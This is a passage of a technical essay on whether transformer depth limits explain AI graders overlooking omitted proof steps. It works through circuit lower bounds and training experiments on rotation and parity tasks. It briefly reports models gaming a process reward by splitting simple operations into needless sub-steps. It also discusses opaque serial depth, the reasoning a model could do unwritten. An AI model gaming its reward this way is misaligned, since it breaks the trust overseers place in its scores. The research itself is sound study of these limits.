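AI graders are similarly lenient with university-level and contest mathematics. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 13 errors by an AI verifier that judged whether a solution's reasoning justified its answer. In ten, the verifier accepted a solution that omitted an important step, though most of these solutions used a technique that could plausibly have led to a correct proof. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a human expert gave half marks to a proof about graphs that omitted the assumption that the graph was connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlooked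 the omission and gave the proof 0.9 out of 1, but GPT-5.2 Pro noticed it.

All of this can be explained without a circuit limit. A deleted step in a grade-school problem is typically one or two operations, and an unstated assumption hides no computation. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes an even smaller gap, in a derivation that left out one rule, that operational dispensers are controlled. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language models judging it accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

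People also miss omissions more often than other errors, although they can reread a text as often as they like. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario. Participants reported an error in 39% of the explanations with a missing premise or inference, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and about 16% of the sound ones. AI models given the same task also missed omissions more often than the other flaws. Omissions may mislead readers however much serial computation they can do, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

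Evidence on process reward models is harder to interpret. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared mathematical solutions that language models wrote with and without a tool for running code. They took pairs of solutions that a process reward model had judged correct, removed some of the steps at random and scored the solutions again. The two verdicts in a pair agreed 89% of the time when 5% of the steps were removed, 86% when 10% were removed and 81% when 20% were removed. Agreement measures only consistency, since the verdicts can agree either because the model missed both sets of deletions or because it detected both.

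Their main comparison covered only solutions with correct final answers. Access to the tool raised the share of missing reference steps from 46.2% to 48.8%, and the process reward model's average score fell from 76.7 to 71.1. The missing steps may have lowered the score, but the tool also changed the kinds of error in the solutions. None of these experiments lengthened the missing stretch while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show whether a grader lacks depth or overlooks gaps of any size.

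Some graders err in the other direction. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that when a good proof omits a trivial step, ProofGrader can treat a long stretch of later reasoning as unproven and mark the proof far too low. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a verifier that separates critical errors from gaps in justification, and acknowledges that a minor gap may just be a concise argument.

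A grader's operator can reduce the problem by requiring complete traces. The instructions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) tell solvers not to skip computation steps and warn that the judge will lower the grade for anything they don't explain. But rewarding small steps can backfire in training. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that when the average correctness of the steps made up 40% of the reward, models learned to raise their score by splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps. This reward scheme performed worst of those tested.

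Accepting a trace only if every step passes removes this incentive, since extra correct steps cannot make up for a wrong one. But it also means that a single grading mistake can cause a flawless solution to be rejected. If a grader wrongly flags one sound step in 1,000, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 63% of flawless 1,000-step solutions.

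## Putting a real grader's size and input length into the bounds

We can use arithmetic to test the sceptics' first objection, that the circuit theorems are asymptotic and may take effect only on inputs far longer than any a grader will read. Several lower bounds come with a formula that can be filled in with the heads, layers and bits of a real model. Other results instead show how long an input a given number of layers can handle. The figures below are new calculations from the published formulas unless credited to a source.

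### A proved limit for decoders with several layers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit on multi-layer transformers that does not depend on an unproved conjecture. It applies to decoders, in which each token can read only itself and the tokens before it. All the prominent language models use this design.

Chen and colleagues' task is a chain of L table lookups. The solver looks up a starting value in one table, uses the result and a piece of the query to pick an entry in the next, and continues to the last table. A grader checking an expense claim might similarly look up the employee's department, then the department's manager, then the manager's spending limit. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, with the query at the end. The table needed last therefore comes first, and its tokens cannot attend to the query or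 any other table, so the computation at those tokens cannot identify which entries will be needed.

The proof treats the transformer as a conversation between imaginary players. Each table belongs to a different player, another player holds the query, and each layer is a round of messages. Attention passes on weighted sums rather than whole tables, so in each round a player receives only a limited number of bits from each earlier player for every token it holds. The tables get much smaller towards the end of the prompt, so later players receive few bits compared with the size of the tables they need to know about. After every round, Chen and colleagues pick out a large set of possible tables that would have produced the same messages. If two versions of the last table are still in the set after all L rounds and differ in the entry that the query leads to, the player with the query must get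 at least one of them wrong.

How many bits get through depends on the attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side in a layer. Let B be the number of heads, times how many numbers each head outputs for a token, times the bits in each number. The theorem holds for L up to roughly log log n, where n is the length of the prompt in tokens. It states that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the L-table task whenever

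B ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Take a model with 32 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. Its B is 65,536, or 2^16.

| Layers | The theorem applies when | Shortest prompt it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/16) is at least 2^16 | 2^256 tokens, about 10^77 |
| 2 | n^(1/256) is at least 2^16 | 2^4096 tokens, about 10^1233 |
| 3 | n^(1/4096) is at least 2^16 | 2^65,536 tokens |

For a context window of a million tokens, n is about 2^20. At that length n^(1/16) is about 2.4, so the theorem covers one-layer decoders only if B is 2 or less. Under the usual assumption that each number has at least log n bits, which is 20 here, no decoder qualifies. The restriction on L is also severe, because log log n is about 4.3, before allowing for smaller factors that the theorem leaves unspecified. Many language models have between 30 and 80 layers.

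The inequality is a simplified summary of the proof, but the prompts the proof constructs are no more realistic. For the same model, they contain about 2^268 tokens at one layer and 2^2240 at two layers.

The sceptics are therefore right about this theorem for real graders. It is more useful as a result about structure. Chen and colleagues show that a decoder with one more layer can solve the same task with very few parameters, and so can a one-layer decoder that writes L steps of reasoning. If every token can read every other, about log L layers are enough. These comparisons prove that depth can matter a great deal, but they don't show that a real grader will meet inputs too long for its number of layers.

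### One layer, with explicit constants

For a single layer, an earlier result gives far smaller numbers. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered a prompt that lists n people's mothers, then n people's professions, and asks for the profession of John's mother. They proved that one attention layer cannot answer every such question if

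heads × (numbers per head + 1) × bits per number < n log2 n.

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to describe an arbitrary table of n professions, since there are n^n such tables. The left-hand side is the number of bits about that table that can reach the question token in one layer. Each head supplies one weighted sum and one normalising term. The token's attention query is computed before John's mother has been identified, so it can't single out her entry. If the left-hand side is smaller, two different tables produce the same result at the token, and the model gives the same answer to some question whose correct answer differs between them.

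With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left-hand side is 66,048, and the bound applies once n reaches about 5,300. Peng and colleagues also prove that the layer's error rate on random tables and questions must be at least 17% at n = 10,000, and that this minimum approaches one third as n grows. Two tables of 10,000 short sentences each would fit in a million-token context window.

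This limit applies at a realistic input length. Both this result and the one that gives 2^256 concern a single layer on a task where the result of one lookup determines the next, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of more than 10^70. Most of the 2^256 figure therefore comes from slack in a proof designed to cover many layers at once. How much of the figure for two layers is also slack is an open question.

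All current graders have more than one layer, though. The argument fails with two layers, because the first can find the name of John's mother and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't hold for multiple layers.

They also proved a bound for one layer that writes a chain of thought before it answers. To apply a table of n entries to its own output K times, the layer needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of n/B. The proof sets K to one hundredth of that square root, so for the example model K reaches 1 only when the table has about 655 million entries.

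### Parity and the weakness of known circuit bounds

For circuits without majority gates, theorists have much stronger tools. The relevant task is parity, and the bound applies to transformers of constant precision, whose single pass lies in AC0. He and colleagues cite a result of Johan Håstad from 2014. On random strings of n bits, no such circuit of depth d with s gates can be right more often than

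1/2 + 2^(−κn/(log s)^(d−1)),

where κ is a positive constant that they do not specify. Suppose that the string has a million bits, that the circuit has 2^40 gates, or about a trillion, and that κ is 1.

| Depth | Size of the exponent | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 625 | indistinguishable from guessing |
| 4 | 15.6 | 50.002% |
| 5 | 0.39 | no limit, since the formula gives more than 100% |

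Each extra level of gates divides the exponent by 40, so within two levels the bound goes from very strong to giving no limit. A smaller κ would make it fail sooner, and with κ at 1/100 it already gives no limit at depth 4.

The bound becomes empty because shallow circuits of this size can compute parity at this length. A circuit can split the million bits into blocks of 16 and find the parity of each block with a lookup table, which takes 2^15 AND gates and an OR gate per block. This leaves 62,500 bits, and repeating the step four more times reduces them to one. Neighbouring rounds can share a level of gates, which brings the depth down to six, not counting NOT gates. Sharing requires the circuit to compute each parity and its opposite, but the total is still under five billion gates. A trillion gates is more than two hundred times that number, so the ceiling for parity at depth 6 is 100%.

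Six levels of gates are fewer than the earlier translation uses for a single transformer layer, which is more than nine, though that translation assumes somewhat higher precision. At a million bits, this bound therefore cannot rule out a model with dozens of layers.

Once majority gates are allowed, the known bounds are weaker still. Chen and colleagues summarise work, begun by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks in 1997, on circuits of depth d whose gates can compare weighted sums with a threshold. The best proved bounds for these circuits require n^(1+c^(−d)) wires, where a wire is a connection into a gate and c is a constant greater than 1. With c = 2, depth 10 and a million inputs, the bound is about 1,014,000 wires, only 1.4% more than one per input. The standard translation of a single attention layer into such a circuit uses at least n² wires, or a trillion in this example, so a bound of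 this kind excludes no transformer. Chen and colleagues note that proving a bound of even n^(1+1/d) would be a breakthrough.

The situation is worse for the A5 word problem, because the impossibility theorem gives no formula for calculating the minimum circuit size, whether for 100 rotations or 100,000.

However, the weak bounds are poor evidence that shallow circuits are powerful. Peng and colleagues note that complexity lower bounds are rare, hard to prove and often greatly overestimate what the machine can do. For example, their own proof allows the holder of the table of mothers to send the asking token any amount of information in any code, while a real attention head can send only a weighted average. A real architecture could start failing at much shorter input lengths than current methods can prove.

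### What a fixed number of layers can do

Constructions give firmer numbers, because one working example shows that a task is possible. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) designed transformers for two tasks believed to lie outside TC0. The first is recognising a regular language, which means reading a string while keeping track of one of a fixed number of states, as in following a list of rotations through 60 orientations. The second is graph connectivity, which means determining whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. A grader faces this task when it must decide whether a conclusion traces back to a given premise through a network of cited steps.

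For regular languages, the construction carries out the pairing tree inside the transformer. Each token stands for a change of state, as each rotation does. In every round, some positions stay active, and each active position fetches the combined change from a neighbouring stretch of text and merges it with its own. The stretches double in length every time. A position must know whether it is active in the current round, which depends on its remainder after division, and much of the paper's technical work shows that a few layers can compute such remainders. With separate weights for each layer, a round takes four layers and the rest of the computation takes five, so the number of layers needed for a string of length n is

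4 × ⌈log2 n⌉ + 5,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The transformer tests whether two points are connected by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths it checks. It first records which pairs of points have a direct link. A path of at most two links joins two points if they are directly linked or if some midpoint has a direct link to each of them. Applying the same test to paths of up to two links gives all paths of up to four, then eight, and so on. Each doubling takes one layer to test all possible midpoints and another to collect the results. With 18 more layers for setting up and reading off the answer, the transformer needs 18 + 2 × ⌈log2 n⌉ layers for a network of n points.

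In both cases, adding a fixed number of layers doubles the input length a grader can handle, so that length grows exponentially with depth. Going from 32 layers to 80 allows twelve more rounds of merging, which multiplies the length by 4,096.

| | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| String length, as reported | 107 | about 440,000 |
| String length with complete rounds only | 64 | 262,144 |
| Points in a network, as reported | 128 | 2.1 billion |
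| Tokens needed for that network | 2.1 million | about 10^28 |

The reported string lengths are too high because they count fractions of a round. A 32-layer model has enough layers for 6.75 rounds, which gives a length of about 107 (2^6.75), but it can complete only six rounds. The paper's general corollary uses a more conservative inequality and guarantees lengths of 54 and about 220,000.

The connectivity figures give the exact number of layers but leave out the length of the prompt. To test all midpoints at once, the construction needs a blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end, which is n³ tokens for a network of n points. A million-token window therefore has room for a network of at most 99 points, and 32 layers are enough for that many. Larger networks don't fit in the window, so adding layers does not help.

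These constructions also rely on idealised assumptions. Their attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens, while real attention gives every token some weight. They need at least a constant multiple of log n bits per number, and for 262,144 tokens log n is 18, more than the 16 bits that most models use. They also devote every layer to a single task, whereas a deployed grader must parse the submission and interpret its instructions as well.

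However, the construction is far from the best possible use of layers. The four-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained could follow about 30 rotations, for which the construction needs 25 layers. The construction therefore gives a minimum for the length a given depth can handle, and a better arrangement of layers may handle much longer inputs. Its prediction that each doubling of length takes four extra layers held up better in training. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths on the A5 word problem, each doubling took about 4.8 extra layers.

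For a single-pass grader, these numbers support the sceptics' view. Checking a bare answer to 1,000 rotations takes ten rounds, so it needs at most 45 layers, which many current models have. But extra width cannot make up for missing layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth pass stays in TC0 even when its width grows as a power of the input length.

### Counting the serial depth of Gemma 3

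Each layer of a transformer does many operations in sequence, so the number of layers understates how much serial work fits into a pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer measure of how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation between two points that a person can interpret, such as one token and the next. For a single-pass grader, the measure covers everything between reading the submission and giving the verdict.

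The method starts by breaking the model into simple operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the larger, or apply a simple function to one number. Adding up many numbers takes a tree of gates whose depth is the base-2 logarithm of how many there are, rounded up. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, represents each token as a vector of 5,376 numbers. Multiplying that vector by a column of weights takes one step of multiplication and 13 of addition.

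Brown-Cohen and colleagues add up such steps along the longest path through the model. Of its 62 layers, 52 let a token attend only to a window of nearby tokens, and each of these contributes 185 operations. The other ten attend to the whole input and contribute 199 each when the input has 128,000 tokens. Reading in a token and producing the output add another 52, so the total is

52 × 185 + 10 × 199 + 52 = 11,662.

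Input length barely affects this figure, since a submission of 1,000 tokens still gives about 11,520. The figure is not directly comparable to the depth of the TC0 circuits discussed earlier, which use different gates.

A depth of 11,662 operations seems generous. Selecting one entry from the 60 × 60 table of rotations takes about 12 operations, counted this way, so a circuit that deep could apply more than 950 rotations one after another. It could also combine 1,000 rotations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, in a depth of only about 120 operations.

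However, 11,662 is only an upper bound on the model's depth. Depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model, and nobody knows how to find that circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure one circuit that computes the function, but a shallower one may exist. They also wrote a program that counts depth automatically, and it gives 14,856 for the same model. Some of the difference comes from how steps are counted. For example, the program may count adding a constant as a separate step when the preceding sum could have included it without adding depth.

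The count also depends only on the architecture. If every weight in Gemma 3 were zero, the count would still be 11,662, even though the model would give the same output for every input and need no depth. Even a trained model cannot use most of its depth for arbitrary serial work. For example, the 13 levels of addition in a weighted sum can only compute that sum, so the model cannot use them to apply 13 rotations. Training may also leave some layers contributing little to a particular verdict.

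A comparison by layers is therefore more informative. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 62 layers are enough for 16,384 rotations. But their construction lets every layer read the whole input, and only ten of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers can do that. Only those ten could merge distant stretches of a long list, so the formula does not apply to this model without further work.

An upper bound on depth can still rule something out. If a theorist proved that a check needs a chain of more than 11,662 such operations in every circuit of reasonable size, Gemma 3 27B could not perform it in one pass. No one has proved this for any check, for the same reasons that bounds on threshold circuits are so weak. Depth is also useful for comparing designs, because a larger model can have less of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program counts a chain of only 4,096 operations for a 28-layer model with 91 billion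 parameters that activates only some of them for each token. That count used a shorter input than the one for Gemma 3, but input length has little effect on depth.

### Hardness at small sizes

Although these bounds don't reach real graders, some problems are provably hard even on short inputs. In the 1970s, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a formal logic for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that a circuit able to decide whether any given sentence of around 600 symbols is true would need more gates than the known universe could hold, even if each gate were the size of a proton. A sentence of that length takes up less than a page, and the proof relies on no unproven assumptions.

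A grader that had to judge bare claims in this logic would reach a limit at an input length it could easily read. The limit is on total circuit size and applies at any depth, so more layers or more written reasoning would not remove it. But the proof relies on the logic's ability to describe, in a short sentence, a function too complicated for any circuit of feasible size. The A5 word problem can be solved with one small lookup per rotation, so Stockmeyer and Meyer's method gives no failure length for it. Their result shows that complexity theorems can be relevant at finite sizes, but it doesn't give the input length at which a particular grader would fail.

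Peng and colleagues take a similar position on transformers. They call results like theirs "mere warnings" because these hold only above some unknown size, but add that many hard problems become difficult at fairly small instances. As evidence, they cite language models that make mistakes on short chains of lookups. Those models have many layers, however, so the one-layer theorem cannot explain their mistakes. Peng and colleagues also concede that programs now solve very large instances of some problems that are intractable in the worst case. They attribute this to decades of work on algorithms suited to the instances that occur in practice, and argue that a transformer with a fixed architecture lacks that advantage.

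In the running example, suppose an 80-layer single-pass grader that can attend to its whole input in every layer misjudges bare answers to lists of 50 rotations. The construction needs only 29 layers for that length, so a lack of depth cannot be the reason. Weights that follow the rotations correctly should exist, provided that real attention is close enough to the idealised kind. Whether training finds them depends on the examples the model sees and on how much guidance it gets about the intermediate steps, and the formulas include neither of these.

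## Where trained models fail in a single pass

Researchers have trained and tested transformers on the A5 word problem without letting them write any reasoning, and some failed on lists of only four rotations. The circuit theorems concern only lack of depth, which can cause such a failure, but so can training that doesn't find the right weights or trouble reading the question.

### Small transformers trained on rotations

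He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers from scratch on lists of random rotations, with one token for each rotation. The single-pass models had to name the orientation after every rotation, and training gave them the correct one at each position. This method, called dense supervision, gives a model far more guidance than a single correct answer at the end.

On new lists of rotations, accuracy collapsed at 16 rotations for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models. Eight-layer models still gave the correct final orientation 88.6% of the time at 64. He and colleagues also measured how far into a list a model stayed at least 90% accurate at every position. This distance was about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. With two or four layers, it hardly changed when the lists grew longer.

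Going from two layers to four, and from four to eight, multiplied the tracked stretch by about 3.7 each time, so it grew a little more slowly than the square of the depth. In the log-depth constructions, by contrast, adding a fixed number of layers doubles the length. If the trained models had followed that pattern, each two layers added after the fourth would also have multiplied the stretch by about 3.7, and eight layers would have tracked about 420 rotations.

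The experiment could not have revealed a stretch that long, because the longest lists in the comparison had 128 rotations. He and colleagues left out lists of 256 because at that length their training budget was too small even for rotations about a single axis, which require only counting. The three data points, one of them close to the maximum, are consistent with either curve.

These small models had unusually good guidance in training, so their failures are more likely to reflect a real depth limit than those of most language models.

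### Whether the models hit the ceiling

He et al. describe the predicted ceiling for A5 as "exactly met" in models that had learned to write out every orientation but had to answer without those written steps at test time. The models' accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.48% and 1.88%, compared with 1.67% for blind guessing.

But the prediction holds only for sufficiently long lists, and nobody knows whether a list of 128 rotations is long enough. The theorem therefore does not imply the agreement observed in trained models at that length.

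At short lengths, the models that lost their written steps scored far below the ceiling. Their range of 1.48% to 1.88% includes lists of only eight rotations, which single-pass models with the same four layers can solve, so the ceiling for that depth and length is close to 100%. The models fell short of it because they had never learned to work without written steps. Models trained in the same way on turns about a single axis also dropped to chance accuracy, although the ceiling for that task is 100% at every length.

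An accurate model shows that its number of layers is enough for a task, but a failed model doesn't show that more layers are needed, because some untried set of weights might do better. Eight layers are therefore enough for about 110 rotations, since the eight-layer models succeeded there. Four layers might still be enough for 64, even though the four-layer models failed.

### Qwen3 and the rotation tables

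To test the version of the word problem stated in ordinary words, He and colleagues ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 200 lists at each length from 4 to 16 rotations. Without written reasoning, no model got more than six of the 200 right (3.0%) at any length, and guessing would average about three. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached 62% at four rotations and 29% at eight.

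Four rotations are far too few for a depth limit to be the cause. They require at most four table lookups in a row, and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. By Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 64 layers are enough for 16,384 rotations. Extending the growth rate of the small transformers to 64 layers gives a lower figure, but still more than 5,000.

A rival explanation is that the models have trouble looking up entries in the tables. The small transformers learned the effect of every rotation during training, so the full 60 × 60 table was in their weights. Qwen3 has to look up each effect in the prompt, which gives one line of 60 entries for each rotation used. For every rotation, the model must find the right line, pick the right entry and carry the result to the next line. If this is the obstacle, the model should do just as badly on groups where counting would give the answer.

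That is what happened. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy with its reasoning, then with the reasoning replaced by filler of the same length.

| Task | Blind guess | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1.7% | 62% / 1% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| A4 × Z5 (solvable) | 1.7% | 65% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |
| Turns about one axis | 1.7% | 60% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| Coin, flipped or left alone (parity) | 50% | 64% / 56% | 72% / 44% | 91% / 48% |
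| Counting marked items | – | 99% / 97% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% |

Only the first task lies outside TC0 under the conjecture, and the figures without reasoning do not distinguish it from the other two groups. He and his colleagues report that they had expected removing the reasoning to barely lower accuracy on the solvable groups and on counting, and to lower it most on A5 and the coin. That result would have tied the failures to circuit classes, but the prediction did not hold. They correctly add that their theorems only set upper limits on accuracy, so a model's failure on easy tasks is also consistent with them.

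The model also has trouble with the tables when it reasons, even though written steps remove the depth limit. If every rotation carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy would fall from 62% at four rotations to 38% at eight and 15% at sixteen. The actual figures are 29% and 4%. The steeper drop may occur because longer prompts make each lookup harder, or because the model runs out of its 2,048 tokens.

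Still, an inability to read the tables can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scores 62% with reasoning. In a single pass, it seems unable to make several lookups in sequence. A list with one rotation would have shown whether it can make even one, but the shortest lists had four. The model scored 97% on the shortest version of the counting task without reasoning, so answering immediately is not the obstacle in itself.

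*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the missing kind of control. Models read a description of a situation and a series of changes to it, then had to give the result. With no changes to apply, nearly every model was close to perfect, so the models understood the question. Accuracy dropped sharply at two changes for smaller and older models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, while Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o kept acceptable accuracy over more changes. These models are old, but their failures had little to do with reading or a depth limit, since no circuit theorem explains a failure after two changes.

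### In TC0 but hard to learn

The small transformers provide a cleaner test because they did not have to read any tables. The four-layer single-pass models completely solved lists of 128 rotations about a single axis. They had the same architecture and the same number of possible answers as the models that failed on A5, so neither the length of the list nor the training budget accounts for the failure, which supports the depth explanation.

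Single-pass models got only a quarter of the answers right on the other comparison group, A4 × Z5, even though its word problem lies in TC0. This weakens the case that circuit complexity explains the failures. A4 consists of the 12 rotations of a regular tetrahedron, and Z5 works like a dial with five settings. Simple counting narrows the final result to one of 15 classes, each with four candidates. He and colleagues found that the models chose the right class at least 99.9% of the time but the right result about 25% of the time, because they had learned to count and then guessed among the four candidates.

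A second round of counting would have been enough to combine the tetrahedron rotations correctly. Each rotation can be split into zero, one or two third-turns, and either no half-turn or a half-turn about one of three perpendicular axes. The running total of third-turns determines how to relabel the axis of each later half-turn. After relabelling, the order of the half-turns no longer matters, and their combined effect depends only on whether the number about each axis is odd or even. TC0 circuits can do this for sequences of any length, but training did not find this method. So when a four-layer model fails on A5 at 128 rotations, the cause could be too little depth or a failure of training.

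With less guidance in training, single-pass models fail regardless of the task's circuit class. When He et al. trained them on only the final answer, the models did no better than guessing on any of the groups at any length, even on lists of only eight turns about a single axis, which models with dense supervision solve. On parity, they reached 66% accuracy at eight bits and 50% on longer inputs. With dense supervision, 15 of 18 training runs learned parity almost perfectly and the other three stayed at 50%.

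A grader that learns only from right-or-wrong verdicts gets even less information per example than these models did. If it started from random weights, it would probably fail on short lists in every group, whatever the theorems imply about long ones. Real graders start from language models that have already learned a great deal, so the problem may be less severe for them than in these small experiments.

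In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why parity is hard to learn. They measure a task's sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the answer. Every single-bit change flips the parity of a string, so parity has sensitivity n on a string of n bits. The sensitivity of majority averages about the square root of n, because most strings are not close to a tie.

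High sensitivity is a problem for attention because attention takes averages. Changing one bit among n shifts an average by only about 1/n, so the model has to magnify that small difference to change its answer. It can do this with layer normalisation, which rescales each internal vector to a standard spread. If the numbers in a vector are nearly equal, this step divides by something close to zero, which makes small differences large. Hahn and Rofin proved that computing parity on longer inputs requires either larger weights or stronger magnification.

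Weights that rely on such magnification are fragile. Hahn and Rofin showed that even tiny random changes to them ruin the answers on long enough inputs. Training adjusts weights in small steps, and little guides those steps towards a solution when all the nearby weights perform badly. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, the fragility of trained parity models rose steadily with length, while that of majority models was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Some parity runs succeeded, and at 25 bits the error fell suddenly just as the fragility jumped.

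The word problem has the same high sensitivity, because replacing any one rotation with a different one changes the final orientation. This holds for every group, including turns about a single axis. Sensitivity is therefore consistent with the results for models trained only on final answers, which failed similarly on all the groups. It does not explain why models with dense supervision succeeded on single-axis turns but failed on A5.

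When a grader sees only the final answer, the correct verdict is most sensitive to changes in the problem when the submission is right. Changing any single rotation then makes the claimed orientation wrong and reverses the correct verdict. When the claim is already wrong, only one of the 59 possible replacements for a given rotation would make it right.

Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their learnability theorems describe the limit of very long inputs. The theorems also cover only encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, and concern the shape of the error surface rather than the course of training. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proving that the weights that compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs occupy zero volume among all possible weights, so a random starting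 point will almost surely miss them.

Their result also covers reporting the first bit of a string, which Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn well in practice. Both findings can hold because the result applies only to sufficiently long strings. Kövér and colleagues compare the number of strings for which changing any one bit leaves the answer the same with a threshold that depends on the model's width and depth. For four layers and a width of 512, the size of the small transformers above, that threshold is about n^59. This exceeds the total number of n-bit strings until n passes about 530, so the theorem implies nothing about shorter inputs. The objection that circuit theorems are asymptotic therefore applies to this result too.

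Training data can matter even when a model has enough depth. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that decide whether a path connects two points in a network. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task when no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart, and that with non-negative weights it must fail on some networks with greater distances. Two layers are therefore enough for distances of up to nine links. They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random networks of 20 points, and the models became almost perfect on such networks. The same models hardly ever got the whole network right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten points, where the greatest distance is exactly nine links.

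The models had learned a shortcut. Points with many links usually belong to the same connected part of a random network, so counting links often gives the right answer without following any path. Ye and colleagues traced this to training examples with paths too long for the model to follow. Training on those examples reinforced the shortcut. When the researchers removed those examples, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned to follow paths.

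If the same holds for graders, training a single-pass grader on submissions with very long serial gaps could make it worse at checking submissions whose gaps are well within its depth limit. Ye and colleagues showed this effect only for small models on one task, and nobody has tested it on a grader.

### When depth predicts the failure length

The best evidence that depth matters in trained models comes from experiments in which Merrill and Sabharwal varied depth and width separately. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million A5 sequences, again with the correct running product at every position. For each depth, they took the best training run and recorded the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate. Their fitted line is

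layers = 4.8 × log2(length) − 15.8,

and it accounts for 93% of the variation. By this formula, 6 layers can follow about 23 rotations, 12 layers about 55 and 24 layers about 310.

Extra width helped much less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven rotations, while going from 6 layers to 12 added about four times as many. The deeper model also had about half as many weights as the wider one, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in the layers and doubling the depth only doubles it. If the models had failed simply because they were too small, width should have helped at least as much as depth. Extending the fitted line suggests that a six-layer model would need a width of about two million to reach 110 rotations, though the widest model tested had a width of 1,024.

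This agreement between theory and training depended on a curriculum. Merrill and Sabharwal found that their models could not learn long sequences directly, so they trained them on sequences of two rotations, then four, and kept doubling the length. They suspect that a model gets little useful training signal about late positions until it has the early ones right. Without the curriculum, the same architectures would have failed at much shorter lengths, and the results would have appeared to contradict the formula.

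Trained models can also do better than the formula predicts. It gives about 31 rotations for eight layers, but the eight-layer models that He and colleagues trained, with the same width of 512, followed about 110, which by the formula should take about 17 layers. The difference must come from the two studies' different accuracy thresholds and training procedures, since the depth was the same. A failure length measured on one set of trained models therefore can't be applied to another set with the same number of layers.

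Together, the two studies make a depth limit plausible for models trained intensively on one serial task. A general-purpose grader has had no such training on most of its tasks. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B failed at four rotations, although it has eight times as many layers as the model that followed 110.

### Single-pass ability in frontier models

Rotations are an artificial task, and frontier models can do a good deal of ordinary work without writing out their reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise a 2026 study they ran with colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and elsewhere. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, without letting them write any reasoning before they answered.

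For each model, the researchers plotted its success rate against the time people take to answer the questions. A model's time horizon is the question length, in human time, at which it succeeds on half the questions. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days.

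Some of the human times are measurements, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The researchers dropped every question that o3-mini could not solve in eight attempts. Some questions test recall, so part of the growth may reflect more knowledge rather than more reasoning. Ward and colleagues regard the horizon as a lower bound, because reasoning models may perform unusually badly when they have to answer at once. The same caution applies to the Qwen3 results.

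The bigger problem for a question about depth is that minutes do not measure serial work. A person may spend three minutes adding a column of figures that a transformer can add in parallel, or recalling a fact that it retrieves in a few layers. The 1,500 tokens include any that o3-mini wrote but the answer did not require. Answers longer than one token also give the model extra passes. A model can succeed half the time across a mixture of tasks and still fail completely on one of them. Following four rotations in a printed table would probably take a person less than three minutes.

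Sceptics can take the trend as evidence that models have been working well below any depth limit. If the horizon doubled every 373 days for seven years, it grew more than a hundredfold. The number of layers grew far less, at least in models whose design is public. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers, and many recent open-weight models have 30 to 80. Most of the gain must have come from better use of the layers, more knowledge or better shortcuts. A failure length measured on last year's grader is therefore a poor guide to this year's.

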